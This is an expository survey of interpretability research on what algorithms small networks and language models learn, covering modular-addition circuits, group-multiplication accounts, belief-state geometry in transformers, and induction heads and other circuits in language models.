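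Modular addition has a symmetry, so something other than the task must determine which frequencies a network uses. Multiplying every number on the 12-hour clock by 7 turns 7 + 8 = 3 into 1 + 8 = 9, which is also correct. This relabelling leaves the addition table intact but swaps the waves with *k* = 1 and *k* = 5. When the clock has a prime number of positions, such as 113, relabelling can turn any frequency into any other.

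He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trace the choice of frequency to the random starting weights. They prove, for a simplified two-layer network, that frequencies compete within each hidden unit during training. The frequency that starts out strongest and with its phases best aligned grows fastest and drives out the rest. In their main experiments, they trained on every pair of inputs, so a memorised table would have been a perfect solution, but the networks still learned waves. Since the task allowed either solution, that preference came from the architecture and the training.

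### Clocks and pizzas

The identities above require multiplying one number's cosine by the other's. A transformer can do this with attention, which weights one quantity by an amount computed from another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant and so could not multiply this way. They trained both on addition modulo 59. They concluded that the standard transformer used Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which they named the clock, and that the other used a new algorithm, which they named the pizza.

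The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies at 225°, close to the rim. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies at 45°, on the opposite side, and so does that of 0 and 3, nearer the centre. All three pairs add up to 3, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs because |*t*| = max(*t*, 0) + max(−*t*, 0). On a clock with *n* numbers, the score is approximately

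$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{n}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}$$

The first factor shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle, and the second is the clock's score. If the inputs are directly opposite each other, like 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre and every candidate scores zero. A pizza network needs other circles to cover such pairs.

This weakness made the two accounts testable. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, its accuracy fell to zero for inputs certain distances apart, as the pizza account predicts. The standard transformer's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the reduced network's outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

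They then mixed the two architectures in varying proportions. With enough real attention, networks of a given width learned the clock instead of the pizza, and wider networks needed more attention to do so. Zhong and colleagues think this is because width makes the linear layers more powerful relative to attention. The objective and the addition table stayed the same, so the architecture must have determined which algorithm the networks learned. Some networks in between seemed to combine both.

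Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had clearly circular embeddings, and the share was about 6 to 12% for networks with two to four layers. The other embeddings included straight lines and looping three-dimensional curves. The threshold for circularity was strict, so some of these networks may have used circles that the measure missed, but Zhong and colleagues did not work out their algorithms.

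### From clock faces to shuffles

Clock arithmetic is an example of a group, a set with a well-behaved rule for combining any two elements. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups.

It assigns each element *x* a matrix *M*(*x*), in such a way that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network looks up *M*(*a*) and *M*(*b*), multiplies them, and gives each candidate *c* the score

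$$\mathrm{tr}\big(M(a)\,M(b)\,M(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest for the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For a clock, *M*(*x*) is a rotation and the score is twice the cosine in Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, with one family of rotations for each frequency. Shuffles have their own basic families of matrices, which mathematicians call irreducible representations (the word has nothing to do with a network's activity here).

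Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each. In their main network, trained on shuffles of five cards, two families of matrices explained 85% of the variance in the 120 outputs. When they removed the hidden activity corresponding to the product of matrices from the larger family, the loss rose from 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing. But networks trained from 50 seeds differed in which families they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they share particular features and circuits.

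In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture on the same shuffles but found no sign that the hidden layer multiplied matrices, except in the trivial family where every matrix is 1 or −1. They instead explain the network's algorithm using cosets, which here are sets of shuffles that all do the same thing to a particular card.

Suppose a hidden unit checks whether card 1 ends up in position 5 after two shuffles. The first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it puts card 1. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which position it moves to position 5. The contributions cancel only if those two positions are the same, which means card 1 ends up in position 5. A ReLU passes on only positive sums, so another unit with the signs reversed responds to the negative ones. Activity in either unit lowers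 the scores of all 24 shuffles that put card 1 in position 5. By doing this for all 25 pairs of a card and a position, the network can eliminate every shuffle but the right one.

Stander and colleagues supported this with 128 trained networks. In nearly all the hidden units, the input from each shuffle was close to constant within the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the units that lacked this property left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. Accuracy fell to zero when they reversed the sign of one shuffle's contribution, but didn't change when they reversed both. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which computes what the two units compute together, lowered the loss.

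They also argued that cosets could explain most of the evidence for matrix multiplication. In their account, for example, the outputs match the matrix formula because counting the cosets that two shuffles share gives scores that correlate with it. Both teams removed the parts of the network that were unnecessary under their own account, saw little or no harm to performance, and still disagreed about the algorithm.

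### A proof as a test of an explanation

The two accounts describe different properties of the same weights. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, point out that the 4 × 4 matrices in the most commonly learned large family shuffle five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, one for each card. A weight that depends only on where a matrix sends one of these vectors is both constant on cosets and a weighted sum of matrix entries. Wu and colleagues prove that a set of weights has both properties exactly when it comes from vectors that the matrices permute in this way.

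They also describe how the units fit together, which both earlier accounts had left partly open. A complete circuit has at least one unit for every ordered pair of vectors, so a set of five vectors needs at least 25 units. This explains why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' experiments learned one family of 4 × 4 matrices more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of vectors that the less common family permutes has ten members, so its circuit needs 100 units. Across all the families, the smaller this set was, the more often networks learned the family. Chughtai and colleagues had published those frequencies before anyone proposed this explanation, so the match is good evidence that the unified account adds to the earlier ones rather than restating them in new terms.

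Wu and colleagues then turned each explanation into a proof that a network is accurate. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would also prove this, but it requires no understanding. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate how far ahead the right answer is in the idealised version. The symmetry of the circuit makes this lead the same for every input, so one run is enough.
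3. Put an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than that limit. The real network must get those right.

For example, if the right answer scores at least 5 more than any other in the idealised network, and the differences can reduce that margin by at most 3, the right answer still scores highest in the real network.

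Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards. Proofs based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and ran in about a third of the time needed to check every input. Proofs based on cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy for all 100. For most of the other 55 networks, Wu and colleagues' account gave no useful guarantee either. On inspection, many of those networks departed from the account, for example by lacking units for some pairs of vectors.

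The coset account could still be true despite a guarantee of 0%, because it leaves many details of the weights unspecified and the proof has to assume the worst about each. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A high guarantee is much harder to get by accident, because the idealised network's weights have to be close to the real network's.

Interventions were a weaker test of the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew could not fit the account, and the results went in the same direction. Contrary results could have refuted the account, but the results Stander and colleagues got were weak evidence that it was complete.

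### One algorithm for clocks and pizzas?

The clock and the pizza still appeared to be different algorithms for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem breaks a large clock into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine a position on the 12-hour clock. For 7 + 8 = 15, the remainders are 0 and 3, and the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 3. A wave with *k* = 4 depends only on the remainder after division by 3, and one with *k* = 3 only on the remainder after division by 4. Adding these two waves gives the right answer a lead of 1, the same as with *k* = 1 and *k* = 5.

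McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to learn this exact version when the size of the clock has suitable factors. But networks often learned only one frequency that divided the clock evenly, alongside others that didn't, and the researchers saw no meaningful difference between the two kinds of unit. They therefore replaced cosets with approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers a fixed step apart. On the 12-hour clock, for example, the wave with *k* = 5 is positive at 2, 7, 0, 5 and 10, each five hours after the one before.

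But any single wave is positive along one unbroken arc of its circle, so the numbers where it is positive always form an approximate coset. Once we know that a unit follows a wave, saying that it responds to an approximate coset adds almost nothing. The scheme can also cover both clocks and pizzas because it doesn't specify how the network combines the two inputs, which is where they are supposed to differ.

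The work also passed other tests that it could have failed. McCracken and colleagues replaced units with fitted waves in networks of many designs, and the networks often kept 100% accuracy. On a clock with 66 numbers, networks favoured frequencies that form exact cosets. The theory also implies that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of 0.4 on a clock with 113 numbers. A clock a hundred times larger needs only eight for twice that lead. The number that networks learned did grow about this slowly, except that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned every frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. But the calculation applies to any network that scores answers with a sum of such waves, so it isn't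 evidence for one way of computing that sum over another.

Several members of the same team later made the more specific claim that the clock circuit doesn't arise in practice (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and looked at the input to the hidden units of one frequency. If the clock account were right, the attention layer would already have added the angles, and the points for all pairs of numbers would lie on a circle. In both networks, the points instead filled a disc, as midpoints between points on a circle do.

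This is strong evidence against the clock account of that layer, and the result could easily have gone the other way. The two networks must still differ somewhere, though, because Zhong and colleagues had found that swapping the roles of the two inputs barely changed the pizza network's gradients but greatly changed the clock network's.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a clear difference between networks that do the same task. When a network receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, the points form a torus in four dimensions. A linear map can flatten the torus into the disc, but no linear map can turn the disc back into the torus, because the disc no longer records which number came first.

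He and colleagues' account shows how hidden units could finish the calculation without attention. For their theory they use units that square their input, which makes the steps easy to follow. Let *θ*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ and *θ*꜀ be the angles of *a*, *b* and *c* at one frequency. A unit with phase *φ* computes

$$\big(\cos(\theta_a+\varphi)+\cos(\theta_b+\varphi)\big)^2 = 2\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\big[1+\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b+2\varphi)\big]$$

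The sum *θ*ₐ + *θ*ᵦ now appears, but so does twice the phase. If the unit's outgoing weight for candidate *c* is cos(*θ*꜀ + 2*φ*), the average over three units with phases of 0°, 120° and 240° is

$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

The unwanted terms cancel, leaving the pizza score with its first factor squared. He and colleagues found this arrangement in trained ReLU networks, where the output phase was twice the input phase and the phases at each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle.

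### Same scheme, different circuits

Whether all these networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Level of description | How far trained networks agree |
|---|---|
| Waves that all peak at the right answer | In every network that researchers have decoded |
| How the network combines the two inputs | Varies with the architecture |
| How many frequencies it uses | Varies with depth, embedding and seed |
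| Which frequencies it uses | Varies with the seed |

The agreement in the top row extends beyond one-layer transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a small set of waves in recurrent networks too. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes single-frequency units in networks that perform two modular additions at once. The two-layer transformer in *Assign and Add* (2026) must sometimes look up a variable's value before adding, and it seems to use the same addition circuit for numbers and variables. How large language models add numbers is a separate question, since they learn many other things as well.

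The task does seem to influence this shared structure. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) contrasts the circles with neural collapse, a theory of classifiers that predicts a separate, equally distant position for each answer. That arrangement would take *P* − 1 dimensions for a clock with *P* numbers, while a circle takes two and keeps the clock's order. But Zhong and colleagues did not decode every network in their experiments, which is a reason not to call the circles inevitable.

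A broad description can still be a discovery if it rules something out. Any score on a clock is a sum of waves if we allow enough of them, so saying that the network uses waves rules out nothing. The claim that it uses five of 56 waves, and that erasing the others does no harm, could have been false. Wu and colleagues' account meets this standard best, since it explains which families of matrices are common and yields proofs that the older accounts did not. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem meets it when predicting how many frequencies a network needs, but not when "approximate coset" is just a new name for the positive part of a wave.

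Ablation is a useful first check, because an account fails if removing the supposedly essential parts makes no difference. But it can't distinguish between accounts that identify the same parts. A compact proof is a stricter test, since the account has to specify the weights closely enough to guarantee the outputs. According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and colleagues have already calculated bounds on the error of networks trained on modular addition. Researchers could test the claim that clocks and pizzas share an algorithm in the same way, by checking whether one idealised network, adjusted only for frequencies and phases, gives good guarantees for both.

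## Belief states: predicting a transformer's geometry from its training data

Most of the work on grid cells and modular addition explained patterns that researchers had already seen. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) first calculated a geometry from the task, then looked for it in small transformers trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence.

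### What an ideal observer believes

The sequences came from hidden Markov processes. At each step, such a process is in one of several hidden states. It emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the state, and then randomly stays in that state or moves to another. An observer who knows the process but sees only the symbols can't be sure of the state, but can calculate how probable each state is. This list of probabilities is the belief state, and it contains everything in the past symbols that helps predict future ones.

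Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B. The process keeps its current state with probability 0.9, and it emits "0" with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. An observer who starts from even odds and sees "0" should now give A a probability of

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8$$

The process may then change state, so the probability that it will be in A for the next symbol is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If that symbol is "1", the same two steps lower the probability to 0.43. Seeing "1" and then "0" would give 0.57, because recent symbols affect the probability more.

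In general, let the row vector η list the beliefs, and let the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ hold the probabilities of emitting symbol *x* while moving from each state to each other state. The new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Applying the update to every possible sequence gives a set of points, and anyone can plot their shape without training a network. Infinitely many hidden Markov processes can generate the same sequences, so the prediction refers to the smallest.

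### Looking for a predicted fractal

Shai and colleagues first studied Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. The beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences, recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream for every possible input, and fitted a linear map from those numbers to the beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal.

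Two checks suggest that the linear map did not produce the desired picture by chance, which was possible with 64 numbers to combine. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%, and the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input. The fractal also emerged gradually over training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) later fitted the same kind of map to untrained networks and got much larger errors.

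Mess3 can't show whether a network represents beliefs or only the probabilities of the next symbol, because a linear map turns either into the other. The two-state example has the same problem, since the probability of "0" is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the belief in A. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Remembering the first bit doesn't help predict the second, which is a coin toss either way, but it is necessary for predicting the third.

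This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The linear map recovered them, and the distances between the mapped points matched the distances between the true beliefs with an *R*² of 0.95. For distances between next-symbol predictions, *R*² was only 0.31. That low figure is mostly a result of the process itself, because its belief distances differ so much from its prediction distances that points closely fitting the first can't also fit the second. The 0.95 is the evidence that the network keeps more than its next-symbol prediction, since otherwise many of the 36 states would have merged.

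This was a riskier prediction than the grid-cell work made, because once the process is fixed, the belief geometry has no adjustable setting like the width of a place-cell target. The researchers could still choose which layers to examine. For the second process, no single layer represented the beliefs linearly, and the map worked only on the activity of all the layers together. Shai and colleagues reasonably explain that the last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next symbol, but their theory didn't specify which layers would hold the beliefs.

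A network can also predict perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights set by hand by Rick Goldstein, that does this for the second process. Like the bets in Nayebi's theorems, the task constrains what information a network needs more than how the network encodes it. Even the need to store that information is clearer for recurrent networks, which can't reread earlier symbols, than for transformers, which can do so at every step.

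### How attention approximates the update

The 2024 experiments showed that the beliefs were present but did not test how the network computes them. The exact update is recursive, meaning that each belief depends on the one before. An attention layer instead handles all positions in parallel and adds up contributions from earlier symbols. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a layer could compute. It can start from the belief of someone who has seen nothing and add a separate correction for each symbol:

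$$r_d = \Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big]$$

Here *S*ᵈ is the hidden state at position *d* and *z*ₛ is the symbol at position *s*.

In the two-state example, a "0" raises the belief in A by 0.3, and every step shrinks this correction to 0.8 of its size. After one "0" the sum is 0.74, which matches the true belief. After two it is 0.93, compared with a true belief of 0.84, and after three it is 1.09, which is too large to be a probability. A later layer has to fix these errors.

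Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of labour in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. In Mess3, corrections shrink by a factor of 1 − 3*x* per step, where *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. The attention weights decreased with distance at almost exactly this rate, largely regardless of which symbols appeared. Immediately after attention, the activity formed a fractal that differed from the belief geometry and closely matched the formula above over a middle range of settings. The next layer then reshaped this fractal into the belief geometry.

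The theory also predicted that a single attention head would be unable to do the calculation when *x* is greater than 1/3. The factor is then negative, so a symbol that counts in favour of a state at one step counts against it at the next, but attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did predict worse and had an incomplete geometry. In networks with two heads, one head supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

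In this case the researchers predicted some of the network's computational steps as well as the information it represents, but they needed to know both the architecture and the task. They have not fully worked out how the last layer bends the geometry.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, describe a similar small transformer differently. They trained it on another three-state process and found that its attention concentrated on recent symbols. Its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor that uses only the last eight symbols. They call this a finite-window algorithm. This algorithm may not differ much from Piotrowski and colleagues' attention step, which is also a weighted sum over past symbols. In one of Piotrowski and colleagues' networks, the corrections shrink to 0.55 of their size at each step. Less than 1% remains after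 eight steps, so cutting off the sum there would change little.

### Other architectures and processes with several parts

Riechers and colleagues repeated the test with transformers and three kinds of recurrent network. Besides Mess3, they used two processes that no finite set of hidden states can generate, although a vector of three numbers can summarise the past. They call these processes "quantum" and "post-quantum" after the mathematics that describes them, but the networks were ordinary. Simplex (2025), the research group behind much of this work, calls the result a generalisation because the original theory implied that activity should lie within a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions).

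All four architectures developed the predicted shapes. For transformers and LSTMs, the angles between mapped points matched the true geometry with an *R*² of at least 0.99. For the two new processes, the *R*² for the match to an approximation that remembers only three symbols was between 0.36 and 0.56. The researchers measured the angles after fitting the linear map, so the result doesn't show that the raw activity has the same angles. The match is linear, like the one between networks and the visual cortex, but much closer.

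*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that the LSTMs trained in its experiments failed to maintain this geometry. Mamba, a recurrent architecture that selects what to store based on the input, developed the same geometry as transformers but through a different mechanism, so networks with the same belief geometry can use different algorithms.

When a process has several independent parts, the task also doesn't determine the geometry. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five small processes into one stream by giving each combination of their outputs its own symbol, 432 in all. The belief about each part consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it takes two dimensions. A network could represent the probability of every joint state, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or keep five separate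 beliefs, which takes ten. Both give the best possible predictions if the parts are independent. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance; the joint representation would have needed 135. Widening the residual stream to 480 dimensions, enough for either representation, gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. This links the parts, because a symbol that is implausible for one part is probably noise and should count for less as evidence about the others. Keeping five separate beliefs therefore loses information. The transformers still compressed their activity to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and with heavy noise they later expanded it. Since the task favoured the fuller representation throughout, the early compression must have come from inductive bias. Recurrent networks also tended towards separate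 beliefs, but the wider ones spread their variance over more dimensions.

### Language models given a new process

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models without training them further. They filled each prompt with 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which they designed. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear map fitted to 1,000 positions recovered the beliefs at 4,000 others, with a best *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process.

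Those scores overstate how much the models track. Balcells and colleagues also used sequences in which each letter depended only on the previous one, or on nothing, and tried to recover the beliefs that the full process would imply. For three of the four families of processes, the scores were still high, probably because a wide layer preserves enough about recent letters for a linear map to reconstruct much of the belief. The gap in scores between real and simplified sequences is better evidence of tracking. Most of the processes showed this gap, and it was larger where the theory predicted it would be (correlations of 0.59 to 0.86). Some further settings showed no gap.

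They also overwrote the activity at the last ten positions with activity corresponding to a different belief. The models' predictions moved towards the ones that belief implies, and inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. This suggests that the models use the information, but changing a belief usually changes the next-letter probabilities too. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the information in a belief beyond those probabilities affects later predictions.

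It is less clear that the models compute beliefs by anything like the exact update. Qwen3.5-9B, the study's main example, typically predicted about as well as an ideal observer who sees only the last three to five letters. Dai and colleagues compared 12 language models with standard prediction algorithms on 75 processes, and no algorithm matched the models throughout. In Qwen3-1.7B, the belief was easy to read from the first three layers, but replacing all the activity there at the tested position did not redirect the prediction. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also easy to read, but replacing activity did not redirect the prediction at any layer.

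Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the answer from a limited window of recent symbols. In the models' later layers, interventions based on a window of four symbols worked better than those based on the last symbol alone or on another standard algorithm. But interventions based on the exact belief also redirected Qwen3-1.7B's output, so these tests don't settle whether it computes the exact belief or the approximation.

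### When nobody knows the process

Belief states can't be calculated for ordinary text because the process that generates it is unknown. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a residual stream has. A model would have to compress it, and the theory doesn't yet predict what the model would keep.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) got round this by adding a known hidden variable to text. A language model wrote ordinary prose while Jerpelea pushed its activity towards one of eight unrelated features, arranged in a ring. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the active feature stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. A smaller transformer then learned from the text alone. A linear map from this transformer's activity predicted the ideal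 observer's beliefs with an *R*² of 0.49.

Jerpelea trained a control model on text in which the feature could jump to any of the other seven, and this model still scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising which feature was active, which a model can do without learning how the features follow one another. Only the remaining 0.08 can come from learning the ring.

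The arrangement of the eight states gives better evidence. Jerpelea averaged the model's activity for each state, using only the text before the first switch so that traces of a neighbouring state couldn't create a false ring. The true circular order fitted these averages best out of the 2,520 possible orders, but it did not stand out in the control models. The ring was faint, however, and didn't appear in the two directions where the averages varied most.

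Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B without first training any into it. The search found 13 groups of features whose joint activity seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape. Levinson then tested whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, while none of three comparison groups built from random features passed either version. That difference could be chance. If five of the 16 groups were going to pass regardless of how they were built, all three comparison groups would still fail 29% of the time. Steering the model along the shapes didn't separate the two kinds of group either, since one comparison group scored higher than seven of the eight groups tested from the search.

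Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says it doesn't confirm that the shapes represent beliefs. The search could find triangles, but no calculation had specified which triangles should be there or what their corners should mean. Levinson proposes building collections of text in which people can reliably check the value of a hidden variable, so that researchers could again predict the shapes before searching for them.

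## Circuits in language models: whether one task has one mechanism

A language model is trained only to predict the next token, but it learns thousands of behaviours, such as completing a repeated phrase or adding two numbers. Researchers usually study one behaviour at a time, looking for the circuit that carries it out, and they call the behaviour a task even though nobody trained the model on it separately. Two models may share a mechanism because the behaviour requires it, because they learned from similar text, or because both reused something they had learned for another purpose.

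### How researchers find a circuit

A standard example is indirect-object identification, which Kevin Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in 2022. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers write many such prompts and pair each with a corrupted version that reverses the answer. Here, making Mary the giver changes the answer to "John".

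They then need a score, *m*. For this behaviour it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token. To test one connection between components, they run the model on the original prompt but replace the signal on that connection with its value from the corrupted prompt. This is called patching, and a large fall in *m* means the connection matters. Patching every connection separately is slow, so researchers often use attribution instead, which estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

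$$\Delta m \approx (h' - h)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

Here *h* is the original signal and *h′* the corrupted one. The researchers average the estimates over all the prompts, keep the connections with the largest effects, and corrupt everything else. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score the resulting circuit *C* by its faithfulness:

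$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

*G* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every connection corrupted. If *m* is 3 for the whole model, −3 with every connection corrupted and 2.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 0.9. Researchers commonly accept the smallest circuit that reaches 0.8, and that circuit often has less than 5% of the model's connections.

A faithful circuit is a list of parts, and researchers still have to work out what each part does. The list may also be incomplete, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that there is no definitive way to check. Because the circuit-finding procedure averages over all the prompts, it returns one circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently.

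### Induction heads

The strongest candidate for a universal mechanism in language models is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared and the current token is "Mrs", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two attention heads in different layers:

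1. A previous-token head stores at each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Dursley" now holds a record of "Mrs".
2. At the new "Mrs", the induction head searches for positions whose record matches the current token. It finds "Dursley" and copies it towards the output.

A standard one-layer transformer can't do this. A head computes where to attend by comparing the information at two positions, and without an earlier head, the position of "Dursley" contains no information about the token before it.

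Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. Memorised phrases don't help predict random tokens, so the test isolates copying from context.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning as how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This improvement rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. Neither change happened in one-layer models. On a passage from *Harry Potter*, the models became better at predicting repeated phrases but worse at predicting the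 first "Mrs Potter" after "Mrs Dursley" had appeared twice, as one would expect of an induction head.

Because many things change early in training, Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They altered the architecture so that each head could match against a blend of a token's key (the vector that other positions compare themselves with) and the previous token's key:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

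The model learns α during training, and σ converts it to a proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning.

They did not remove heads from their large models, because the cost of testing every head grows faster than the model does. Their own ratings of the evidence reflect this (MLP layers transform each position separately):

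| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The alternative they found most compelling is that larger models form other kinds of multi-layer head at the same time as induction heads, and that these other heads account for much of in-context learning. Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model also helped to translate between languages and match abstract patterns. These few examples make a broader role for induction heads plausible, but don't establish it. Researchers were still debating the role of induction heads in in-context learning in 2025, according to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic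 Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025).

The evidence that induction heads form in most language models is much better than the evidence that they explain in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order. But the same change occurred when they trained small models on a different dataset. Tigges and colleagues also found induction heads in Pythia, a separate family of models. In most of those models, the heads appeared soon after the model had seen two billion tokens.

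Even so, induction heads don't all work the same way. Olsson and colleagues report signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds a code for each token's position to the residual stream. An earlier head finds the previous "Mrs" and copies its position to the current token. The induction head then adds one to that position and attends to the token there. The models in the main study couldn't do this, because they don't put positions into the residual stream. Both mechanisms pass the test on random tokens, so the test identifies heads that behave alike, though the architecture influences how they do so.

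### The same algorithm in different heads

In indirect-object identification, Tigges and colleagues found an algorithm that persisted even when the heads carrying it out changed. In Pythia-160m, which has 160 million parameters, it has three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) use this to steer later heads away from "John".
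3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

The researchers followed the model through training on 300 billion tokens. One head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. In another behaviour, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence stopped doing so near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer took over. Performance held steady through these changes.

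Tigges and colleagues patched the paths between heads at many points in training to check whether the algorithm also stayed the same. For each step of the algorithm, they measured how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected type. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles. The results were similar in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, although the larger models also used heads that detect duplicate tokens and needed more components overall.

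Tigges and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for a shared algorithm in language models, because they made corresponding interventions in every model they compared. Their description is fairly broad, though, because it only identifies types of attention head. At one step, heads of the identified type account for just over 50% of the effect, and other kinds of head account for the rest. All the Pythia models also share a basic design and training data, so we can't attribute the agreement to the behaviour alone. Tigges and colleagues say that their results may be limited to this family, and that harder behaviours may allow more algorithms.

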